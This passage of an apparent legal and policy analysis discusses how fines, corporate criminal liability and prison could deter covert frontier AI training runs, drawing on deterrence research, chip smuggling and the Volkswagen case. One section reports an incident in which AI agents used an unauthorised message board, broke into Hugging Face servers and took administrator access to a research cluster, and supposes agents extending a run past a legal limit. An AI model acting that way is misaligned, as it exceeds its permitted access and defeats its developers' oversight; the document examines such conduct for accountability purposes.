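Companies and people can also move to places where the courts cannot reach them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the "disappearing defendant", whom the authorities fail to catch, from the judgment-proof one, who cannot pay. Insurance and minimum-asset requirements do not help when the courts cannot reach the company. If moving abroad reduced the chance of conviction in the worked example from 60 percent to 10 percent, the required penalty would rise from $33 billion to $200 billion.

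Moving abroad is costly for a developer that needs huge data centres and wants to keep its American and European customers. It is more attractive to a small group that can rent chips there and plans to use its model only for research. Sanders and Casar would try to prevent such moves through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. If a foreign government protects the company or runs the project itself, a domestic fine has almost no effect.

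### Equity fines

If a court took shares instead of cash, it could raise the limit on what a company can pay. Under the equity fine that Coffee proposed in 1981, a convicted company would issue new shares to a fund for crime victims, and the fund's trustee would then sell them. In a later example, a company worth $20 billion is fined $4 billion. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 25 million, giving the fund a fifth of all its shares. The existing shareholders would lose a fifth of their stake, but the company would keep its cash and could still pay its staff and creditors.

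An equity fine suits a young developer with little cash and a high valuation. Its share price reflects the profits investors expect, so the state can take part of those profits immediately by taking shares. For a developer worth $200 billion, the $33 billion penalty in the worked example would amount to about 17 percent of the shares. Coffee also expects managers to fear an equity fine because it would reduce the value of their stock options and could let a hostile bidder acquire a large block of shares.

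Coffee designed equity fines for companies listed on a stock exchange. For a private developer, a court would have to estimate the company's value, perhaps from its latest funding round. The threat of a takeover would do little to deter founders who control most of the votes. Coffee answered concerns that equity fines would discourage investment by noting that few companies in the 1970s raised capital by selling shares. AI developers have raised enormous sums that way, so the fines could affect their funding more than he expected. This would make the penalty more frightening but also more damaging to the company's lawful work.

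Employees who own shares would have a reason to object to a secret project before it started, but once it was under way, they would lose money by reporting it.

In his 2022 article, Coffee suggests limiting the penalty and gives double the company's gain as one possible maximum. That limit would also weaken the penalty considerably, because a fine of twice the gain deters only if the chance of punishment is above 50 percent. In the worked example, the fine would be $10 billion and its expected cost $1.5 billion, against a gain of $5 billion. Scotland and Australia have studied equity fines and drafted legislation, but Coffee thinks the United States is unlikely to adopt them.

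### Fines tied to turnover, time and profit

A turnover-based fine is calculated from a company's current sales, even though the gain from a covert run depends on the sales it hopes to make later. A $33 billion fine on a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion would be 83 percent of that turnover.

A daily fine grows for as long as the violation continues. At $50 million a day, a 100-day violation would cost $5 billion, which equals the gain in the example but is still far too little when the chance of punishment is 15 percent. The fine would have to be about $333 million a day. The total also depends heavily on when the fine starts and stops. If it starts only after a regulator orders the company to stop, a company that remains undetected pays nothing. If it runs from the first day of training until the company declares the model, a developer that kept its model secret for two years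 would owe $36.5 billion at $50 million a day. A fine that runs until the company declares the model also gives it a reason to confess early, because each further day of silence adds to the fine.

Confiscation takes away whatever the company gained, so it can recover more than a capped fine when profits are large. But it cannot deter by itself, because a company that loses its gain only when caught still profits on average. In the worked example, the state would have to take the $5 billion gain and add a fine of more than $28 billion. Confiscation is also difficult when the company has used the model internally. A court can order the company to hand over revenue or delete the model, but its researchers will remember what they learned, and later models may already contain the improvements.

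### The case against very high fines

The people who pay for a corporate fine are often not the ones who broke the law. Coffee traces the cost from shareholders to creditors, then to workers who lose their jobs when the company cuts spending, and sometimes to customers who pay higher prices. A $33 billion cash fine on an AI developer could also harm businesses that depend on its models. Equity fines would spare most of these people, though not shareholders who did not know about the run.

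Harsh penalties can also make punishment less likely. Becker observes that because police and courts are expensive, governments are tempted to combine severe penalties with weak enforcement, but judges and juries may then refuse to convict. Coffee describes how a company facing a large fine could warn politicians, unions and local newspapers that it will have to close plants, which puts pressure on the judge to be lenient. In the United States, the company can also argue on appeal that the fine violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines. If doubling the penalty in the worked example made courts half as likely to convict, the expected penalty would stay the same.

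A company that has done nothing wrong may also settle to avoid the risk of ruin. If it has a 10 percent chance of losing a $30 million claim, its expected loss is $3 million, so settling for $2.5 million saves money on average. Disputes over how to count training compute could put honest developers in this position, especially if a long case frightened away investors. Clear counting rules would reduce the danger, as would fining honest mistakes less than deliberate lies.

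A very high penalty can encourage a company to continue a run it has already started. Under the bill from Sanders and Casar, a company faces dissolution for merely attempting to violate the ban. A week into the run, it may see no benefit in stopping, and finishing the model might give it something to bargain with. The bill is more flexible for individuals, because 20 years is the maximum and a judge could give a shorter sentence to someone who stopped early. The summary describes no such range for companies. Lawmakers could preserve a reason to stop by making the penalty increase with the size and duration of the run, and by reducing it substantially for a company that shuts the run down and reports it before investigators arrive.

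## What past enforcement shows about corporate deterrence

In Becker's model, companies break the law less often when punishment becomes more likely or more severe. No company is known to have been punished for a covert training run, so the evidence has to come from other offences. Researchers have tested the model for decades on offences such as pollution, price-fixing and fraud, and most of the effects they find are small or uncertain.

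### Studies of corporate crime

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Effect sizes put results on a common scale, so studies of different offences can be averaged. It compared new laws, punitive sanctions such as fines, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations had a more consistent effect on both companies and the individuals within them.

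Two years earlier, largely the same team had reached a gloomier conclusion in a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) drew on 106 studies and calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and none of the four concerned punitive sanctions. Even the significant effects could be small. For companies facing a combination of measures, the average correlation between enforcement and compliance was 0.114, which means that enforcement was associated with about 1.3 percent of the variation in compliance (0.114 squared).

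The 2014 results for inspections and other regulatory policies were contradictory. Eight effect sizes from comparisons between groups of companies averaged a large reduction in offending (0.87 standard deviations). Eighteen correlations averaged a slight increase, which could easily be due to chance. The review found a consistent effect only on individual managers, based on just four effect sizes.

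### What a null result means

Some researchers measure deterrence by giving managers a fictional scenario and asking whether they would break the law. Others use official records to check, for example, whether companies that faced more inspections had fewer recorded violations. Managers may not behave as they say they would, and the records omit undiscovered offences.

That second problem can make successful enforcement look like failure. Suppose a group of factories commits 100 violations a year and inspectors find 20 percent of them. The government doubles inspections, so inspectors find 40 percent, and the factories respond by cutting their violations to 60. Recorded violations rise from 20 to 24, although actual violations have fallen by 40 percent. Regulators also tend to inspect the companies they already suspect, which can create a misleading link between inspections and crime.

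Small samples add to the uncertainty. When Simpson and colleagues averaged five comparisons of companies that did and did not face punitive sanctions, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a very large increase in offending to a very large decrease. A null result this imprecise is almost no evidence on whether punishment works. Ten correlations gave a narrower interval, from −0.02 to 0.18, so a modest deterrent effect is possible but a strong one is unlikely in the settings they covered.

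Weak data can also exaggerate deterrence. Simpson and colleagues found stronger effects in older studies and in those with less rigorous designs, so there is no reason to assume that better research would show that punishment deters companies.

Covert training also belongs to the part of corporate crime that is hardest for researchers to measure. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020), in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, note that no systematic procedure exists for estimating how much corporate crime stays hidden. Corporate crime is such a broad category that an average may not describe any particular offence well. It includes both a company that forgets to file a report and one that moves billions of dollars through shell companies. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018), in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, use their own data to argue that meta-analysis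 is problematic in a field this poorly defined.

The updated review by Schell-Busey and colleagues was due by August 2021 under its 2020 protocol, but an evidence map by the research organisation 3ie lists it as ongoing. Newer work on narrower questions is more favourable to inspections. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, found that inspected workplaces had a 25 percent lower risk of injuries than uninspected ones and a 32 percent lower risk of breaking safety rules, although the confidence interval for the second figure just includes no effect. Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, reviewed 35 articles and found inspections more effective than sanctions, which had mixed results. Their review was not systematic,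 and the Dutch financial markets regulator paid for most of it.

A labour inspector can see that a machine has no safety guard, but a data centre inspector may not be able to see whether a rack of chips is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Inspections would therefore deter covert training runs at declared sites only if inspectors could establish what the chips were doing.

### Certainty and severity

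The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. One of the studies behind this view found that offending in Florida barely changed when people turned eighteen, although they moved from juvenile to adult courts and faced much harsher punishment. Another examined California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than a comparable group with one, a modest effect for such an extreme sentence.

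A short punishment can work well if it is nearly certain. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a brief jail stay was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns, so lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence. If the same is true of AI executives, raising a maximum sentence from 10 years to 20 would deter them much less than making one year in prison a realistic prospect.

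This probably applies to executives too, because they tend to have a lot of social standing and income to lose. Nagin points out that an arrest can deprive people of their standing and livelihood, whatever sentence they receive.

It is less clear that certainty matters more than severity for the company itself. Most of the evidence concerns individuals and street crime, and van Rooij and Fine, in *How to Punish a Corporation*, warn against assuming that it applies to companies. They note that more frequent inspections, which should make punishment more certain, have had mixed effects. This may be because deterrence begins only above some minimum chance of punishment, which corporate enforcement rarely reaches, or because companies respond to more enforcement by hiding their violations better. Even a successful case may cost the offender little, because authorities often fail to collect fines.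 Van Rooij and Fine cite a collection rate of 4 percent for the US Department of Justice.

Severity may matter more to a company than to a teenager who steals a car, because the company has lawyers and accountants who can work out the penalty it faces. Van Rooij and Fine cite research suggesting that many companies know surprisingly little about how regulators enforce the law, but a frontier developer with a large legal department is probably better informed than most. Some fines, like California's, are too small to deter even when they are certain.

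### Smuggled AI chips

American export controls have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and people who conspire to break them can go to prison for up to 20 years. Despite these penalties, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved computing capacity equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

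Epoch AI combined two estimates, one of which tracks chips leaving lawful supply chains. Indictments and news investigations describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that were allegedly diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowered this number to account for false allegations and shipments that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting median estimate is 530,000.

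The other estimate starts from the grey market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers, which Epoch AI puts at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which could be about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, giving a median of 700,000 chips. For both estimates, a simulation repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the plausible ranges, which is why the final range is so wide.

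Two alleged schemes account for almost 90 percent of the documented chips. One involves servers made by the American company Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The first estimate also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes this share is about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The report's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, and a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. Because the 25 percent figure is an assumption, the report is not evidence that smugglers face a 25 percent chance of getting caught.

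To measure how much chip smuggling the law has deterred, one would need to know both how many chips people smuggled and how many they would have smuggled if they had faced no penalties. If the second number is 700,000, the threat of prison stopped almost nobody, but if it is 5 million, the threat stopped most of the trade. Smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025, but the United States also tightened its controls in April 2025, which gave people more reason to smuggle.

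The prices of smuggled hardware are weak evidence that the penalties have some effect. Epoch AI notes that this hardware may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Part of that markup presumably compensates people for the risk of prison, and the markup must put off some buyers. But it also reflects scarcity and the cost of using middlemen, so it doesn't measure the effect of the penalties alone.

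### Who has been punished for smuggling

Prosecutors have recently brought much larger cases. In October 2025, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and the company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Sentences can be much lighter than the maximum. In June 2026, a California court sentenced a man to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

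The Super Micro case is more relevant to covert training because it shows how determined people may deceive inspectors. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the alleged scheme to around October 2023, nearly two and a half years before the charges. Prosecutors allege that inspectors who came to count the servers saw non-working dummy machines because the real ones had already gone to China. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, the indictment also describes a recording of people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection.

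One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and the third defendant remains at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

In December 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of diverting Nvidia servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The indictment supports Epoch AI's decision to include the company, although the allegations have yet to be proved in court.

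Established companies have mostly faced financial penalties. Fortune (2026) reports a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chip-making equipment to China. Fines this large may deter companies if detection is reasonably likely. If half the sale price was profit, the penalty was four times the gain, so a company making similar sales would lose money on average if its chance of being punished exceeded 25 percent.

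The government has also sent mixed signals about its chip controls. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced charges over smuggled H100 and H200 chips just as President Trump said the United States would allow H200 sales to China and take a 25 percent cut, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). People may take a prohibition less seriously if they expect the government to lift it soon. AI developers could treat a compute threshold the same way if lawmakers keep revising it.

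Chip smuggling resembles covert training in that both involve the same hardware, offer large commercial gains and depend on convincing paperwork. Smuggling also shows that a large amount of computing capacity can escape official notice. By the median estimate, the smuggled chips could support 8 to 20 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, if someone could gather them together.

But smugglers are often easier to replace and harder to punish than a frontier developer. In one case, the alleged buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. A shell company has no reputation or future profits to lose, whereas a major AI developer could lose its customers, investors and staff. Selling smuggled chips is also legal inside China, so American courts cannot easily reach sellers there. An established American developer is therefore probably less willing to break the law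 than the scale of smuggling suggests.

Covert training may be easier to hide than smuggling in other respects. Smugglers have to move heavy equipment across borders and find buyers, and each broker is a potential witness. A developer that already owns its chips can start a secret run without buying or shipping anything.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's emissions fraud was the same kind of offence as an AI developer training a model in a declared data centre and lying about it. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully during them. On the road, the software reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. According to the company's 2017 plea agreement, the scheme began in 2006, after managers realised they could not build a diesel engine that met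 the new American standards and still attracted enough customers.

Outsiders discovered the problem almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on ordinary roads in 2013. It expected the American models to perform well. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. After the results appeared in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted using the software only in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its next models.

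The deception had lasted about nine years, and the company spent the last 16 months of it stalling regulators who already had evidence that something was wrong. An AI developer that stalled regulators for 16 months could finish at least four of the largest training runs, one after another.

In the United States, Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. Buybacks, repairs, compensation and penalties elsewhere raised the total cost above €30 billion. The prospect of such losses could have been a powerful deterrent if the company had foreseen them. In 2016, Volkswagen defended its failure to warn investors by arguing that the largest previous American fine of this kind was $100 million for about 1.1 million cars, or roughly $91 per car. The argument was self-serving, but the precedent was real, and a company relying on it would have badly underestimated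 the penalty. Delay weakened the threat further. At the 15 percent discount rate used earlier, someone planning the scheme in 2006 would have valued a fine due in 2017 at about a fifth of its amount.

Several people received prison sentences. In 2017, a federal judge in Detroit sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months and the manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years. American prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. German courts moved more slowly. In 2023, a court in Munich gave Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, a suspended sentence and a fine. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years and the former head of drivetrain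 electronics to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. These verdicts, which the defendants could still appeal, came almost ten years after Volkswagen's admission.

Earlier punishments in the same industry had not ended such schemes. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Cummins, settled American claims over similar devices at a cost of about $1 billion. In 2024, Cummins agreed to pay another $1.675 billion over engines in pickup trucks from the 2013 to 2019 model years, without admitting wrongdoing. The first settlement may have deterred other engine makers, but companies that were deterred do not appear in court records.

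Volkswagen's case suggests that a large company with a valuable brand may cheat when its engineers cannot meet a rule at an acceptable cost. It also shows the danger of relying on a test the company can recognise and prepare for. But Volkswagen sold its cars to the public, so anyone could borrow one and measure the exhaust, while outsiders cannot test a model that a developer keeps to itself. Much of what Volkswagen paid also went to compensating owners and buying back their cars, and a developer that used a secret model only for research would have no customers to repay.

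## When a company is criminally responsible for a training run

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States, so prosecutors never had to prove at trial what the company had done and known. If an AI developer contested a charge, they would have to prove both. A company acts and thinks only through people, so a court needs a rule for deciding whose acts and thoughts count as the company's.

These rules matter most for bans with criminal penalties, like the one Sanders and Casar propose, and for general crimes such as lying to federal investigators. The penalties in the California, New York and EU laws are civil or administrative.

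### The American rule

Under respondeat superior, a rule American courts borrowed from agency law, an employee's crime counts as the company's if the employee acted within the scope of the job and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company (Just Security, *Artificial Guilt*). *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) describes the rule as a shortcut that treats employees' acts and thoughts as the company's own. The Supreme Court approved its use for crimes in 1909, in a case against a railway company and its assistant traffic manager over illegal rebates to favoured customers.

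Courts have interpreted both conditions broadly. *Caring About Corporate Due Care* (2020) cites a 1972 case in which Hilton Hotels was found guilty even though its employees had disobeyed instructions. In a later case, against Sun-Diamond Growers, a potential benefit to the company was enough for liability, although the crime harmed it substantially.

Suppose a law makes it a crime to knowingly train a model with more than a set amount of compute. A research team goes over the limit because its model is still improving. The team's managers notice that the run is taking longer than planned but avoid asking why, and nobody tells the board.

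An American prosecutor would start with the researchers. The company pays them to train models, and it benefits from a better one. If any of them knew that the run had passed the limit, the company is guilty. Neither the board's ignorance nor a written policy telling staff to stay below the limit is a defense.

The wording of the offence could change this result. A person usually acts "knowingly" if they know the facts, even if they do not know they are breaking the law. Some regulatory crimes, including export-control violations, require a person to act "willfully", which means knowing that the conduct is illegal. Under that wording, a researcher who knew the size of the run but had never heard of the limit would be innocent, and the prosecutor would need to find someone else who acted willfully.

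The managers' knowledge matters if the researchers had lost track of how much compute they used. A court can treat wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of incriminating facts, as knowledge. In 2011 the Supreme Court said that the person must believe the fact is very probably true and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who suspected a violation and told the team to stop reporting its compute use would probably meet both requirements, but one who was too busy to ask would not.

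### The English rule

English law used to make large companies much harder to convict. Prosecutors generally had to show that the crime was committed by the company's "directing mind and will", which in practice meant a board member, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Even a director might not qualify. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* describes a 2018 ruling on Barclays in which the judge looked for people with full discretion to act independently of the board. Under this test, the company in the example would have escaped conviction, and its directors would have had good reason to stay ignorant.

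Since 29 June 2026, a company has also been guilty of any UK offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the definition includes heads of technology, and that foreign companies can be liable if their senior managers are subject to UK criminal law.

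In the example, the person in charge of all model training would almost certainly be a senior manager, but the leader of one small research team probably would not. The prosecutor would have to prove that the senior manager committed the offence, not just that they supervised the people who did. If Britain had the same compute law, the case would depend on whether the head of training knew about the violation or deliberately ignored signs of it. An American prosecutor could hold the company criminally liable for a junior researcher's violation.

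English law is harsher on a company once a senior manager is guilty. Prosecutors do not have to show that the manager meant to benefit the company, and the company cannot defend itself by proving that it had good safeguards. A version of this test limited to economic crimes took effect in December 2023, but by May 2026 prosecutors had brought no cases under it.

### Adding up what employees know

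Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. Suppose one researcher knows that pretraining used 70 percent of the permitted compute, and another knows that reinforcement learning used a further 40 percent. A compliance officer knows the limit but has seen only the first figure, and tells the regulator that the run is below the limit. Together, the three employees know that the run exceeded the limit by 10 percent, but none of them knows it alone.

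Under the disputed doctrine of collective knowledge, a court can combine what different employees know and treat the company as knowing all of it. In the best-known case, from 1987, the Bank of New England had failed to report large cash withdrawals by a customer who cashed several cheques at a time. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, and a federal appeals court approved the instruction. Without such a rule, a company could protect itself by dividing information among its staff.

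Other courts have been wary of the doctrine. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected it in a civil false-claims case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, because it could make a company liable for fraud when no employee had lied or been reckless. Combining what employees knew can show that a company had the information to make an accurate report, but not that anyone intended to deceive the regulator. English courts have generally refused to combine several people's knowledge into one guilty mind.

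The doctrine would help a prosecutor most against a company that was careless about counting its compute. If managers had deliberately split up the figures to keep everyone ignorant, the prosecutor might not need the doctrine, because the managers' plan would itself be evidence of wilful blindness or conspiracy.

### When AI agents exceed the limit

Suppose a developer tells its AI agents to improve a model's test scores and lets them schedule jobs on a large cluster. The agents find idle chips and extend a training run past the legal limit. No human intended this or knew about it. An AI agent is not legally a person, let alone an employee or a senior manager, so the prosecutor has no obvious way to convict the company under either the American or the English rule.

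The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows that AI agents can already act on this scale without human direction. Around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board and around 700 took part in the attack, according to a METR and Redwood Research investigation cited in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

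They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, as the company acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That cluster supported the virtual machines that OpenAI's agents worked in. Similar access to a training cluster could let agents start or enlarge a training run.

According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a person who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems this way would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Some of the agents' recorded reasoning would look incriminating if a person had written it. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and "risky" before returning to its goal of finding a solution. But no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

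*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that prosecutors could focus on the humans' recklessness. One part of the Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. The paper argues that it could be reckless to test a powerful hacking model with its safeguards disabled and a possible route to the internet. It also cites a 1991 case in which the court upheld Robert Morris's conviction even though his self-replicating program had spread and caused damage without further direction from him.

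The weakness in this argument is that the access must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris released his program to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI had tried to confine its models. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic British hacking offence also requires an intention to gain unauthorised access, and raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system.

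OpenAI had warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the problem was. A court that accepted collective knowledge could combine what these groups knew, but it would still find no one who intended to break into Hugging Face.

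Lawmakers could punish reckless violations of a compute limit as well as knowing ones, which would make it easier to convict developers whose agents break the limit. Even then, prosecutors would probably need evidence that people had ignored specific warnings. Just Security describes how a jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people, although prosecutors argued that executives knew about the defect. Prosecutors also declined to charge Uber when one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Developers would now find it harder to claim surprise, because they have seen from the Hugging Face incident what their agents may do.

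### Treating AI agents as employees

In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis proposes closing the gap by extending respondeat superior to AI. A company would answer for an algorithm as it does for a human employee if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. He requires both conditions because either one alone would make companies liable for too much.

The developer in the example would probably meet both. It chose the agents' instructions, supplied their chips and could shut them down, and it would benefit from the larger run. A company can be guilty through employees who disobey it, and a court could take the same view of agents that evade the developer's safeguards, though the developer might object that it no longer controls them. A prosecutor would find it harder to prove a benefit from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the agents' efforts did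 not improve their evaluation scores, so the prosecutor would have to argue that a potential benefit was enough.

Besides the agents' conduct, the crime requires a guilty mind, and Diamantis has suggested ways to attribute one to the company. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) proposes that courts should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is stored on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. On this view, if the company's logs recorded a compute total above the limit, a court could find that the company knew about the violation even if nobody had opened the logs. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (2019), he argues that the law should treat a company using algorithms in employees' roles as having the same mental state as a company whose employees show the same pattern of behaviour.

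This would remove an incentive to give risky jobs to AI agents, since under present law a company may be safer from prosecution when an agent does the job than when a person does. But a large developer's servers store far more information than its staff could read, and treating all of it as corporate knowledge could turn an honest accounting error into a serious crime. It would also be hard to show a pattern from a single oversized run.

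Slabe, a researcher at ERA Cambridge and former lawyer, admires the proposal but objects that under respondeat superior, a developer with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none. He also thinks a pattern of harmful AI conduct could be hard to prove, because investigating what AI systems did is complex and expensive.

### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe would instead punish the company for its own failure to prevent harm. His model is section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which came into force in September 2025. The offence is punishable only by a fine, and a large organisation commits it if an employee, agent, subsidiary or other person working on its behalf commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation can avoid conviction by proving that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was not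 reasonable to expect any.

The prosecutor does not have to show that anyone in senior management knew about the fraud. If a similar offence covered compute limits, managers who avoided asking about the long training run would weaken the company's defence, because reasonable procedures would have required someone to ask. Ministers probably could not add a compute-limit offence to section 199, since they can add only money-laundering offences and offences that involve dishonesty or otherwise resemble those already listed. Section 199 also requires a person to have committed the underlying fraud, so an exact copy would not cover a violation by AI agents alone.

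Slabe therefore drops the requirement of an underlying crime. The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by law, and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offense would cover the secret research models that SB 53's definition largely leaves out.

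His offence would not, however, cover a hidden run that has harmed no one, because harm is the first element of the offence. This is true even though the company may have broken a compute limit, deceived a regulator and created a dangerous model. If the model later caused enough harm, the prosecutor could bring a case, and the company would struggle to show that it had been careful with a model it had hidden from inspectors. But the punishment would come too late to prevent the harm, and a company that expected to keep its model under control would have little reason to fear the punishment.

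Lawmakers could adapt his approach by basing liability on the unauthorised run itself. A developer would be guilty if its staff or AI agents used chips it controlled to exceed the limit, unless it proved that it had reasonable controls, such as automatic caps on compute and alerts that a human had to answer. Prosecutors would not need to identify a guilty employee or decide what an AI agent intended.

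The defence matters because the alternative is strict liability. Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory crimes with modest penalties. He also worries that convicting careful companies would weaken the stigma of a conviction and discourage useful work. But if the defence is allowed, a wealthy developer could use compliance manuals and expert witnesses to make poor safeguards look reasonable.

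### Deferred prosecution

A company facing a strong case may never be convicted. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files a charge but suspends the case while the company pays a penalty, cooperates and reforms. The prosecutor drops the charge if the company keeps its promises, but can resume the prosecution if it breaks them. In Britain a judge must approve the terms, while American judges have much less power over them.

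The main argument for these agreements is that a conviction can destroy a company and hurt people who did nothing wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction for obstructing the investigation into Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Prosecutors also avoid the risk of losing at trial. In a case about covert training, an agreement could require the company to hand over its logs, help identify the people responsible and accept outside monitoring of its compute.

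Critics reply that companies treat the agreements as a business expense. The company keeps its clean record, and the threat to resume the case may not be credible. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived regulators about its 737 MAX aircraft, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. The Justice Department concluded in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal, and a new agreement in 2025 again let the company avoid a conviction.

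Whether such agreements weaken deterrence depends on the size of the discount. In the earlier example with a $5 billion gain, the penalty had to exceed $33 billion, partly because the state lost 40 percent of its cases. If every charged company settled instead, the chance of punishment would rise from 15 to 25 percent, and a penalty above $20 billion would be enough. A settlement at 60 percent of the trial penalty would therefore preserve the deterrent. A $5 billion settlement would have an expected cost of $1.25 billion, so companies would still profit on average from breaking the law.

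This calculation leaves out the other consequences of a conviction, which can include exclusion from government contracts. A developer that sells to the government might fear exclusion more than the fine, though it may escape exclusion through an agreement that avoids a conviction. Prosecutors may also hesitate to ruin a company whose models the government depends on.

In Britain, these agreements are available for failure to prevent fraud but not for most of the offences that the 2026 Act newly attributes to companies through their senior managers. Unless lawmakers added a compute offence to the list, prosecutors would have to choose between a full prosecution and none. Slaughter and May expect some prosecutors might become more cautious about charging companies. Simons Muirhead Burton's *Taxi for "directing mind and will"! A suitable vehicle has arrived* adds that a company cannot resolve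 these offences faster by reporting itself and cooperating. A developer that discovered a secret training run by its own staff would therefore have less reason to report it.

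## Prison and personal liability for executives and researchers

Prison punishes lawbreaking managers directly, while they may lose very little when their company pays a fine. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the US Supreme Court quoted a congressional committee's complaint that some food and drug manufacturers saw criminal penalties as "a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business."

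### Why people may be easier to deter than companies

An employee usually gains far less from a covert run than the company does. In the earlier example, the run is worth $5 billion to the developer and the chance of punishment is 15 percent, so the penalty has to exceed about $33 billion to deter the developer. If an engineer would earn an extra $1 million for working on the run and faces the same chance of punishment, the sentence only has to be worse for the engineer than losing about $6.7 million. Several years in prison and the end of a well-paid career may well be that bad.

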